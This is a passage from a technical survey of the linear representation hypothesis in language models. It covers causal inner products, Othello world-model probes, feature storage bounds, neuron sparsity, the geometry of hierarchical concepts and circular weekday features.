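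Intervening on a concept requires a different vector from reading it. Adding *v* to the activation changes the log-odds above by v·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). To change the gender of the next word but not its language, *v* must have a positive dot product with the gender direction and a dot product of zero with the direction from English to French. Suppose that in two dimensions the gender direction is (1, 0) and the French direction is (1, 1). Adding (1, 0) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king", but it raises the log-odds of French over English by the same amount. Adding (1, −1), which is 45 degrees from the gender direction, changes only the gender.

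But training does not determine angles like this one. The probabilities depend only on dot products between activations and unembeddings, so doubling the first coordinate of every unembedding and halving the first coordinate of every final activation would leave every output unchanged. It would change the angles between the word vectors, so an ordinary cosine between two concept directions has no fixed meaning.

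Park and colleagues proposed choosing the measure of angle that makes concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as gender and language can. They call this measure the causal inner product. In the example it is

⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂

For the gender direction (1, 0) and the French direction (1, 1), this gives 0, as it should. If *u* is the gender direction, the formula reduces to v₁ − v₂, which is the ordinary dot product of *v* with the steering vector (1, −1). Park and colleagues proved that the causal inner product converts reading directions into steering directions whenever there are enough independent concepts to span the space, so the three senses then describe the same thing.

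Nobody can list that many independent concepts, so the researchers estimated the inner product from the unembeddings of the whole vocabulary. This assumes that knowing the language of a randomly chosen word reveals little about its gender. According to Lee and colleagues, experiments on the model LLaMA-2 found directions for gender, translation, plurals and capital cities, among others, but not for the relation of part to whole. The independent concepts were also nearly perpendicular, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because later work cited by Lee and colleagues shows that even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with many dimensions.

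The theory is also limited to the last layer, because the formula contains no other activations. It requires concepts that come in pairs of words, but many concepts, such as a particular bridge, have no natural opposite.

### Othello and the Golden Gate Bridge

One of the best-known pieces of evidence for directions was first taken as evidence against them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million random games of Othello. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The model received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules, but it learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to determine from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

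Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% for an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear step had an error rate as low as 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels the probes predicted. Because the model predicts the moves of both players in turn, they trained probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the percentage of squares each kind of probe classified correctly. Always guessing a square's most common state at that point in the game would score 61.8%.

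| Probe | First layer tested | Fifth layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is the current player, or if it is "yours" and White is the current player. Finding the colour therefore requires checking whether two yes-or-no facts match, which no flat boundary can do, for the same reason that none can compute "exclusive or". Each of the two facts can have a direction even though the colour has none. Whether the same network's representation of the board counted as linear therefore depended on how the discs were labelled.

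Nanda and colleagues also used the directions to steer the model. In 1,000 positions, they added a vector at every layer to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" or back, then checked the model's moves against the rules for the altered board. Without the edit, the model wrongly included or left out 2.72 moves on average. Adding the vector reduced this to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusted activations step by step using a nonlinear probe. The network's later computation therefore used these directions. But from about the middle of the game, the correct moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model probably has another way to find legal moves when few squares are left.

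In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were very similar. This is better evidence that such models represent the board than that they represent it in any particular format. The Othello work gives the strong form of the linear hypothesis some support, but it also shows why the hypothesis is hard to test. A failed linear probe may only mean that researchers chose the wrong labels, so it cannot refute the hypothesis by itself.

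In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in a middle layer of the company's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used a sparse autoencoder, so they did not have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. They also found directions for insecure code, flattery and deception. Lee and colleagues report that strengthening the bridge direction steered the model's text towards the bridge. This shows that moving along the direction is enough to bring up the topic, but not that everything the model has learned about the bridge lies along it.

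The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" spread quickly after these results. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed used the hypothesis, without testing it, to justify using linear probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

### Why training might produce directions

One explanation comes from the softmax formula. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat a text as settling some yes-or-no concepts and leaving others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. Suppose the model has learned that, whenever a text leaves gender open, the odds of the female word over the male one are the same for every pair of words. Then for every such text *x*,

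λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(woman) − γ(man))

If two offsets have the same dot product with every activation λ(x), they must be equal except for a part that is perpendicular to all of these activations. The assumption about the odds is strict, however. It holds if all concepts are independent, but in real text a word's gender is related to many other things.

Jiang and colleagues therefore give a second argument, about texts that determine the gender of the next word. After "She is the", the probability of "king" relative to "queen" should be close to zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so gradient descent can always reduce the loss a little by making the offset γ(queen) − γ(king) longer. Each step adds a combination of the activations for texts that require a female word, minus a combination of those for texts that require a male one. The offset from "man" to "woman"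 is built from the same activations. As both offsets get longer, their random starting points matter less, and the angle between them shrinks to zero. The proof covers a simplified problem with only one concept. A further theorem shows that if the activations are also trained, the offsets between them align with the offsets between words.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, offsets for the same concept had an average cosine of at least 0.97, where 1 means they point exactly the same way. LLaMA-2 matched the theory less closely. For example, the researchers averaged the difference between its activations for the same sentences in French and Spanish. This average difference was more similar to the offsets between French and Spanish words than to most unrelated offsets, but the cosines were well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may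 need more than one dimension. Their theory also assumes that every concept has only two values, so it does not cover concepts with more, such as the day of the week.

A different line of work asks why only some relations come out linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They estimated a matrix W and a vector b for each relation so that

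object ≈ W · subject + b

where "subject" is the activation for the country in an earlier layer and "object" is the final activation, from which the model produces the capital. This is a looser sense of "linear" than a direction. A single offset would have to move every country by the same step, whereas a matrix can move each one differently.

To test the matrices, the researchers used them to edit the subject's activation, for example to make the model answer that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. In OLMo-7B, the share of successful edits for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times its subjects and objects appeared together in the training text. The average success rate was above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together at least about 1,000 times. This threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size, and about 4,000 for the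 smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers also tested versions of the OLMo models saved during training, and relations that had passed the threshold early in training were usually linear by then.

Stars and their constellations were an exception to the link between knowing a fact and representing it linearly. These pairs appeared together only about 21 times on average. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits succeeded only 44% of the time. The model must retrieve many of these facts in a way that a single matrix does not capture. The correlations also do not prove that frequency causes linearity, since common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Training models on text with deliberately altered frequencies would be a better test.

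Neither explanation accounts for where researchers usually find the clearest directions. The softmax theory applies to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues point out that probes and steering for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning tend to work best in the middle layers, and they list this as an open problem. In one study of a 28-layer model, the fifteenth layer worked best.

Part of the answer may be that the theory and the experiments concern different kinds of concept. The softmax argument is about differences between possible next words, such as "king" and "queen". The sentiment of a film review is a property of the text so far, and the last layer doesn't need to keep it once the network has used it to choose the next word. In the photo classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, probes kept improving up to the last layer, but they were predicting the same categories that the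 network had to output. This difference might explain why the signal fades towards the end of a language model, but not why it is linear in the middle. Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect directions that does apply to middle layers. Each layer starts by taking dot products, so it can easily read a concept that an earlier layer stored as a direction. This doesn't prove that training produces such directions.

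### Storing concepts and reading them back

The argument about easy reading combines two requirements that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate. A layer stores *m* concepts linearly if its activation is the sum of z₁a₁, z₂a₂ and so on, where aᵢ is the vector for concept *i* and zᵢ is the amount of it present. The next layer can read a concept linearly if there is a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within some error ε of zᵢ. Multiplying this out gives

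bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all other concepts j

The first term is the signal and the rest is interference. If there are more concepts than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and its total depends on how many concepts are active at once, which we assume is at most *k*. The number of dimensions needed then depends on how the concepts are read, as follows, leaving out constant factors.

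| Method of reading | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any method | k log(m/k) are enough |
| Linear probes | k² log m are enough |
| Linear probes | k² log(m/k) / log k are necessary |

The first row is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct a signal from few measurements. Its method considers all the combinations of concepts that could have produced the activation and picks the one whose amounts have the smallest total size. No single layer of a network can do this. The other two rows are new. Garg and colleagues proved that the necessary number is essentially the same if a probe only has to answer yes or no, by comparing its score with a threshold. Adding the simple nonlinear step that usually follows a dot product in a network does not help either.

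The proof of the second row allows a worked example. It gives each concept a random vector whose coordinates are all 1/√d or −1/√d, and uses the same vector to store and to read it. With the constants from the proof, 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions are enough. Let ε be 0.5, which is just enough to tell a concept that is present, with a value of 1, from one that is absent, with a value of 0. For a million concepts, the formula gives:

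| Concepts active at once | Dimensions that are enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 220 |
| 5 | 5,500 |
| 10 | 22,000 |
| 20 | 88,000 |

Storing a billion concepts instead of a million would increase these numbers by only half. But going from 5 active concepts to 20 would multiply them by 16, while k log(m/k) would grow by a factor of about 3.5. The number of concepts active at once therefore matters much more than the number stored. A text about a poodle could activate several concepts at once if "dog", "mammal" and "animal" each have their own direction.

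These figures guarantee correct readings even in the worst case, when the interference from all the active concepts adds up. Usually much of it cancels out. With random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, each active concept contributes about 0.016 to the interference, with a random sign. For 20 active concepts, the total is typically about 0.07 and almost never reaches 0.5. A network that can tolerate rare errors could therefore use far fewer dimensions than the worst-case guarantee requires. So a shortage of directions is not a good objection to the linear hypothesis, although the proof does not show that trained networks use this capacity.

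Garg and colleagues also showed that a concept can be stored along one direction and read along a quite different one. Linear reading only requires each probe vector to be nearly perpendicular to the storage vectors of the other concepts. In the earlier example of gender and language, if a layer stores gender along (1, −1) and French along (0, 1), the probes (1, 0) and (1, 1) read them without interference, even though the storage vectors are 135 degrees apart. In a more extreme construction, all the storage vectors point in almost the same direction, and each is almost perpendicular to its own probe. This construction is impossible if every vector has a length close to 1, because a concept's storage and probe directions then nearly coincide.

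This matters for sparse autoencoders, which learn one vector to detect each feature and another to rebuild the activation from it. Garg and colleagues point out that researchers have been unsure which of the two is the feature's "true" direction. If a concept can be stored with one vector and read with another, there may be no single true direction, and a small angle between two probes does not show that the network stores the two concepts similarly.

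### Single neurons

The directions discussed so far can point anywhere in the space. A neuron is a single coordinate inside an MLP, so its direction is one of the axes. Elhage and colleagues thought the MLP's nonlinear step could encourage concepts to line up with neurons, because it acts on each neuron separately. But they thought this alignment was rare in language models, where a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. That belief was a major reason researchers developed sparse autoencoders.

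Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenged the hypothesis by measuring how many neurons account for a behaviour. In one test, they examined the model Llama 3.1 8B's preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on this preference, kept the top ones, and replaced each remaining neuron's value with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. The same number of sparse autoencoder features did no better.

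Earlier comparisons had favoured sparse autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP, where the neurons' values have been mixed together. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units when they used these outputs instead of the neurons' values before mixing. A better way of estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features.

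The researchers also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The method selected 257 neurons for this question. The researchers picked 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. These are simple tasks, and the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the results do not show that most neurons are this easy to interpret.

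The sign of a neuron's value affects what a direction can mean. In many current models, a neuron's value is the product of two numbers, so it can be far above or far below zero. Arora and colleagues therefore list each of their neurons with a plus or minus sign. Suppose a neuron's value x is at least 1 in texts about capital cities, at most −1 in texts about cooking, and close to zero otherwise. The neuron represents two concepts if we count the whole axis, or one concept per side if we count the sides separately. The concepts are half-spaces that face opposite ways, x ≥ 1 for capital cities and x ≤ −1 for cooking.

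A concept's direction is therefore an arrow that points one way, not a line. Park and colleagues also distinguish the two ends of a direction. In their theory the ends are opposites, such as male and female, whereas the two sides of a neuron can be unrelated. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also sometimes stored two features along exactly opposite arrows when they had too few dimensions.

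When two concepts share an axis in this way, the neuron cannot represent both at once, so for a text about cooking in capital cities, other neurons would have to supply the missing information. A weighted sum that includes the neuron's value would also treat cooking as a negative amount of capital cities. To measure capital cities alone, the network has to set negative values to zero first, which is a nonlinear step. Steering is affected too, since lowering the neuron's value to suppress talk of capitals may push it below zero and make the model write about cooking.

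Even if every neuron represented a single concept, the network would still need superposition elsewhere. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 MLP neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of its own vector to an activation of 4,096 numbers. Those vectors cannot all be perpendicular to one another, so later layers read the neurons' contributions with some interference.

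## Categories and containment inside language models, 2024 to 2026

The theory that Park, Choe and Veitch published in 2023 covers concepts that come in pairs, such as male and female, but "animal" has no natural opposite. Its most important relations are to the concepts it contains and the concepts that contain it, and a direction alone cannot express these. Researchers have since tried to represent containment using directions, either by giving each direction a length or by combining several half-spaces to represent one concept.

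### Giving a direction a length

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector that, when added to the final activation, makes the next word more likely to be an animal without affecting which animal it is. The unembeddings of "dog" and "sparrow" must then have the same dot product with this vector, as must those of all other animal words. By the same argument, the unembeddings of all words that do not name animals share a single lower dot product with the vector, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero.

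A direction has no length, so Park and colleagues chose one by requiring every animal word's score to equal the squared length of the animal vector. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors could be (1, 1) for animal, (2, 0) for mammal and (0, 2) for bird.

| Word | Position | Animal score | Mammal score | Bird score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| sparrow | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
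| chair | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The step from animal to mammal is (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues proved that this holds for every subclass, provided that vectors with the required properties exist. The argument runs as follows:

1. Subtracting the animal vector from the mammal vector gives a vector with one score for mammals, a lower one for other animals and zero for everything else. In the example, these scores are 2, −2 and 0.
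2. This vector therefore represents the contrast between mammals and other animals.
3. Adding the animal vector must leave that contrast alone. Under the causal inner product, which makes reading and steering directions coincide, the two vectors must then be perpendicular.

The relation is asymmetric, as containment should be. The step back from mammal to animal is (−1, 1), and its dot product with the mammal vector is −2, not zero. Each further level adds another perpendicular step, so vectors get longer as concepts get more specific. But a perpendicular step does not prove containment, because many unrelated vectors also meet this condition. As the earlier proof requires, the half-spaces don't nest across the whole plane, though the sets of words in them do.

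A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, fish}, becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape with one corner for each value. Three values give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron, as long as the model can set the probability of each value freely. The polytope represents the choice between kinds of animal, not a region that contains all the animals, and the animal vector is perpendicular to it.

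### Nearly a thousand WordNet categories

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma 2B, a small language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. To estimate the causal inner product, they "whitened" the unembeddings by shifting them so that their average was zero and stretching the space so that they spread equally in every direction. For each category, they looked for a vector along which the category's words had similar values, far from zero.

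The researchers fitted each category's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. If a word's score is divided by the category vector's squared length, the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. Held-out members averaged close to 1 in most categories, and random words averaged close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors among the words, held-out members also scored close to 0. The steps from parent categories to their children were nearly perpendicular to the parents' vectors, and results for LLaMA-3 8B were similar. The right angles disappeared without whitening.

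In another test, steering with a vector of length one that pointed from plant to animal raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It changed the log-odds of reptiles over mammals by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between a particular reptile and a particular mammal often changed by a factor of three or more. The researchers had fitted these vectors to all the words, including those in the test. As with probes, separating the fitted words well is weak evidence in a space with so many dimensions.

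### The same pattern in nonsense

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, whether or not the concepts mean anything. They ran the original code on five nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects each. An earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" in one category and "banjo", "skyscraper" and "avocado" in another. The nonsense categories produced the same right angles and polytopes as the animal categories. The animal categories also produced them when the researchers replaced Gemma's trained unembeddings with random ones.

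They explained the right angles with a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular to one another. Suppose someone declares that *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and that *a* is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". If each concept's vector is the average of its letters' vectors, and each letter's vector has length one, then

blegg·lant = 1/3 and blegg·blegg = 1/3

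The step from blegg to lant is therefore perpendicular to blegg, although both concepts are invented. (Adding the vectors, as the critique does, gives −2 for this product, but Park's rule for lengths requires averaging them.) The dog and the sparrow in the earlier example are also perpendicular, and "animal" is their average.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the token vectors perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions is typically only about 0.02, so the example still holds approximately. Polytopes are even easier to get, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in a high-dimensional space almost never do.

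Golechha and colleagues also found that the vectors for joy and sadness were nearly perpendicular, and argued that opposites should point in opposite directions. This objection is weaker, because in Park's theory joyful words score zero on the sadness vector, just as sparrows score zero on the mammal vector. The opposition appears in the difference between the two vectors, which can steer a model toward either emotion.

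### What the controls leave standing

Park and colleagues did include controls for accidental right angles. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. But Lee and colleagues point out that this contrast is close to trivial. If a random vector *r* is perpendicular to the child's vector *z*, then

r·(z − r) = −r·r

which can't be zero. If *r* and *z* are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71, whatever they represent.

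In the other control, Park and colleagues kept the true parents but shuffled the word vectors. The right angles remained. They explained in an appendix that averaging random vectors is enough to produce right angles if the child's words are a subset of the parent's. They therefore drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines then stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

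This is better evidence, though not specifically of hierarchy. For unrelated words, the drop follows from the sampling. Two separate samples share only some of their words, so the child's average overlaps less with the parent's average than the parent's average does with itself. If the parent has twice as many words as the child, simple averages of perpendicular vectors give a cosine of −0.24. For real categories, it matters little which words are sampled, because words for animals, for example, have something in common. The control confirms that real categories are coherent. But if a parent's vector is roughly a weighted average of its children's vectors, the steps from the parent to its children cancel out, and so do their dot products with the parent, so an average near zero is unsurprising for any coherent categories.

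Two other results do not follow from geometry alone, and they show that the unembeddings do reflect the taxonomy. Vectors fitted to some of a category's words could be used to recognise the others, and sibling categories such as mammals and birds had similar vectors. Both results disappeared when the words were shuffled.

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simple explanation. Words that are close together in WordNet tend to appear near one another in text, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with the number of links between them. They prove that, in an idealised tree with two branches at every fork, word vectors learned from these co-occurrence statistics separate broad branches along the directions in which the vectors vary most, and finer branches along directions in which they vary less. In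 a small taxonomy of organisms, for example, one direction separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

They sampled many small trees from WordNet and found this pattern in both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings. The pattern was much weaker when they shuffled the words. They then built artificial vectors from the fitted exponential curve alone and repeated Park's test on them. The steps from parent to child were again nearly perpendicular, so a model doesn't need a special mechanism for hierarchy to produce this geometry. The test doesn't show whether a model uses the geometry, which could help later computation even if it is a by-product of word statistics.

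If the levels are perpendicular, separate directions for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would overlap heavily, so Park and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for "animal" plus the steps from it to its subclasses. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used this arrangement to test sparse autoencoders, with perpendicular directions for concepts at different levels but some interference between those at the same level.

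### Parents and children in the middle layers

The work on Gemma's unembeddings covers only single tokens at the model's output. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied earlier layers and names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. They used five hierarchies, covering places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a matrix and an offset that turn a child's activation into its parent's. Evan Hernandez and colleagues had introduced this kind of map in 2024 for relations such as which instrument a musician plays. Running the map backwards from a parent gives a direction, such as "part of Japan", for everything directly under that parent.

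The method identified a child's parent by picking the direction with the highest dot product. It was tested on branches left out of training. For places, the training data covered Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test data covered Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method found the right parent in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the hierarchy, compared with 29% to 47% for averaging the children's activations. These figures cover only relations that the model had already answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

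The researchers also tried to change the model's answers. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France, added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became more likely than "France". Such edits succeeded in 35% to 67% of cases, compared with 5% to 42% for directions based on averages. When they applied maps from one hierarchy to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but the edits mostly stopped working. So a direction that can be used to identify a concept's parent is not always one that the model uses to name that parent.

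These directions recover individual links but do not guarantee containment. For the Chinese city of Leping, the method gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region, although India is not in Eastern Asia. It correctly put dolphins among the cetaceans, the group that includes whales, but then put them among the fish. Each level has its own map, so the answers at different levels can be inconsistent.

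### Concepts as lists of attributes

Xiong (2026) proposed in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* that a concept is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each of its attributes. A bird might be anything that has feathers, lays eggs and can fly. The idea combines the linear representation hypothesis with formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory for deriving concepts from a table of objects and attributes.

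| Object | Hoofed | Ridden | Striped |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | yes | yes | no |
| zebra | yes | no | yes |
| cow | yes | no | no |

A formal concept consists of a set of objects and a set of attributes that determine each other. The attributes must be exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects must be exactly those that have all the attributes. This table has four formal concepts:

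| Objects | Attributes |
|---|---|
| horse, zebra, cow | hoofed |
| horse | hoofed, ridden |
| zebra | hoofed, striped |
| none | hoofed, ridden, striped |

The horse and the zebra, paired with the attribute "hoofed", do not form a concept, because the cow has hooves too. One concept falls under another if its objects are a subset of the other's, or equivalently if its attributes include all of the other's.

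Any two concepts have a meet, the broadest concept that falls under both, and a join, the narrowest concept that both fall under. The meet requires all the attributes of both concepts, and the join requires only those they share. No object in the table is both ridden and striped, so the meet of the horse and zebra concepts is the concept with no objects. Their join is the concept of hoofed animals, which also includes the cow. The concepts therefore form a lattice, an ordered system in which every two elements have a meet and a join.

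Xiong looks for such a lattice in a language model by giving each attribute a direction *d* and a threshold *t*. An object with vector *v* has the attribute when v·d ≥ t, and a concept's region is the intersection of the half-spaces for all its attributes. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, so a concept with all of another's attributes and more always has its region inside the other's. Representing each concept by a single half-space doesn't guarantee this.

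Xiong proved that directions and thresholds of this kind always produce a lattice, but so does any yes-no table. Xiong acknowledges in the proof outline that the result is standard once the table is fixed. Because the theorem also holds for random directions with arbitrary thresholds, any evidence about language models has to come from the experiments.

### Scoring containment

Attributes rarely separate perfectly, so Xiong replaced strict containment with a score. Each concept gets a profile, a list of its average dot products with the attribute directions, scaled to length one. If *a* and *b* are the profiles of A and B, the score for A falling under B is

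inclusion(A in B) = Σₘ φ(bₘ) σ(aₘ) / Σₘ φ(bₘ)

where m runs over the attributes. The function φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) gives more weight to attributes that are strong in B, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) measures how far A has them.

For example, let the profile for hoofed animals be (1, 0, 0) and the one for horses (0.6, 0.8, 0). Horses score 0.62 for being hoofed animals, and hoofed animals score 0.58 for being horses, so the order is right. But hoofed animals score only 0.61 for being hoofed animals, less than horses do. No entry in a profile of length one can exceed 1, so every score lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The score can rank pairs but does not measure what share of one region lies inside another.

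Xiong took five groups of concepts from WordNet, including 7,342 animals. WordNet doesn't list attributes, so OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed them and recorded which objects had each one. It proposed 100 attributes for animals, such as "has fur" and "lays eggs". Xiong then used labelled objects to fit a direction and a threshold for each attribute. The table below gives F1 in percent for LLaMA 3.1 8B, alongside a baseline that uses averages instead of fitted directions.

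| Domain | Attributes, fitted | Attributes, averages | Subclasses, fitted | Subclasses, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

The fitted directions' highest F1 for attributes was 83.2, for both animals and plants in Gemma 7B, where the averages scored 50.1 and 51.3. Random directions scored between 45 and 50 on attributes. For subclasses, the highest F1 in any model was 77.1, and the fitted directions usually beat the averages there too. On plants in Mistral 7B, however, the fitted directions scored 57.1 and the averages scored 60.5.

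These results are good evidence that many attributes are linearly readable, at least under GPT-4o's interpretation of them. They are weaker evidence about regions. If each half-space recognised 85% of the objects that have its attribute, and the errors were independent, the intersection of five half-spaces would contain only about 44% of the members of a concept with five attributes. An attribute can also pick out the same objects as a category. The animals with feathers are the birds, so a direction for "has feathers" may be the bird direction that Park and colleagues would have found.

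The subclass scores also depend on GPT-4o's labels, which determine the attribute directions. Predicting subclasses from those labels alone would show how much of the hierarchy comes from the choice of attributes and how much from the model under study.

### The meet of a horse and a zebra

Xiong calculates the profile of a meet by taking the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, and the profile of a join by taking the larger. This seems backwards. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the horse in the table is (1, 1, 0) and the zebra is (1, 0, 1). The smaller values give (1, 0, 0), which is "hoofed", the join, and the larger values give (1, 1, 1), the meet. The entries of a profile are attributes, and a narrower concept has more of them. Taking the smaller value for a meet would be right if each entry instead measured how far an object belongs to a concept.

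In a test with 200 pairs of concepts from each domain, these formulas ranked the correct meets and joins higher than random scores or averages did. Each pair had at least one concept below both members and at least one above both. In a strict tree, two categories have a concept below both only if one category lies inside the other. The animal data have 7,473 links between 7,342 concepts, only about 130 more links than a tree of that size would have, so most of the pairs were probably nested. Nested pairs are a poor test of the formulas on categories that overlap only in part, such as pets and dogs.

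Xiong also lists the ten highest-ranked words for six other pairs. The joins are mostly sensible, such as "equid" and "ungulate" for horse and zebra. But the meet of horse and zebra begins with "horse", "pony" and "stallion", and the meet of eagle and falcon includes "hawk" and "osprey". Xiong presents these as intersections, but a pony is not a zebra, and an osprey is neither an eagle nor a falcon. The words are typical examples or close relatives of the two concepts, which a similarity measure would also find. In ordinary classification nothing is both a horse and a zebra, so the correct meet is empty, but a list of the ten best matches always contains words.

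## Circles, rings and curves in activation space, 2024 to 2026

The previous section covered categories, which a word either belongs to or doesn't. Much of what a language model represents can take many values, such as the day of the week, the year or the number of characters in a line. A single direction can represent a value that only goes up or down, but the days of the week repeat in a cycle. In 2024 researchers reported that several language models arrange the days in a circle, which started a debate about what "linear" should mean.

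### When two dimensions make one feature

A point on a circle has two coordinates, but so does a place on a map, and latitude and longitude can be two separate features. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a test for when several dimensions belong together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two parts, *a* and *b*, that meet one of these conditions:

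- Independence: *a* gives no information about *b*, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- Mixture: for some share of the inputs *b* is exactly zero, and the remaining inputs never overlap with these. Their example is a set of dog breeds that each have their own direction.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values, however the axes are turned. Real activations are noisy and meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature came to each one. For the weekdays in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, one coordinate carried at least 0.95 bits of information about the other at every angle they tried.

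They found the circles with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder could rebuild a circle of weekdays from two directions, but both would have to be active for nearly every day, which training penalises, so it is likely to learn many directions that point to different parts of the circle. They therefore grouped learned directions that had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. The weekdays, the months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle in GPT-2, as did the weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

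These three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2 on a combined score for irreducibility. The researchers had already picked them out by eye, and they found few other groups they could interpret. They could not tell whether such features are rare or whether their method missed them.

### One direction, seven days

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0). The table gives each day's dot product with the Monday direction and with the Tuesday direction.

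| Day | Position | Monday direction | Tuesday direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.22 | −0.90 |
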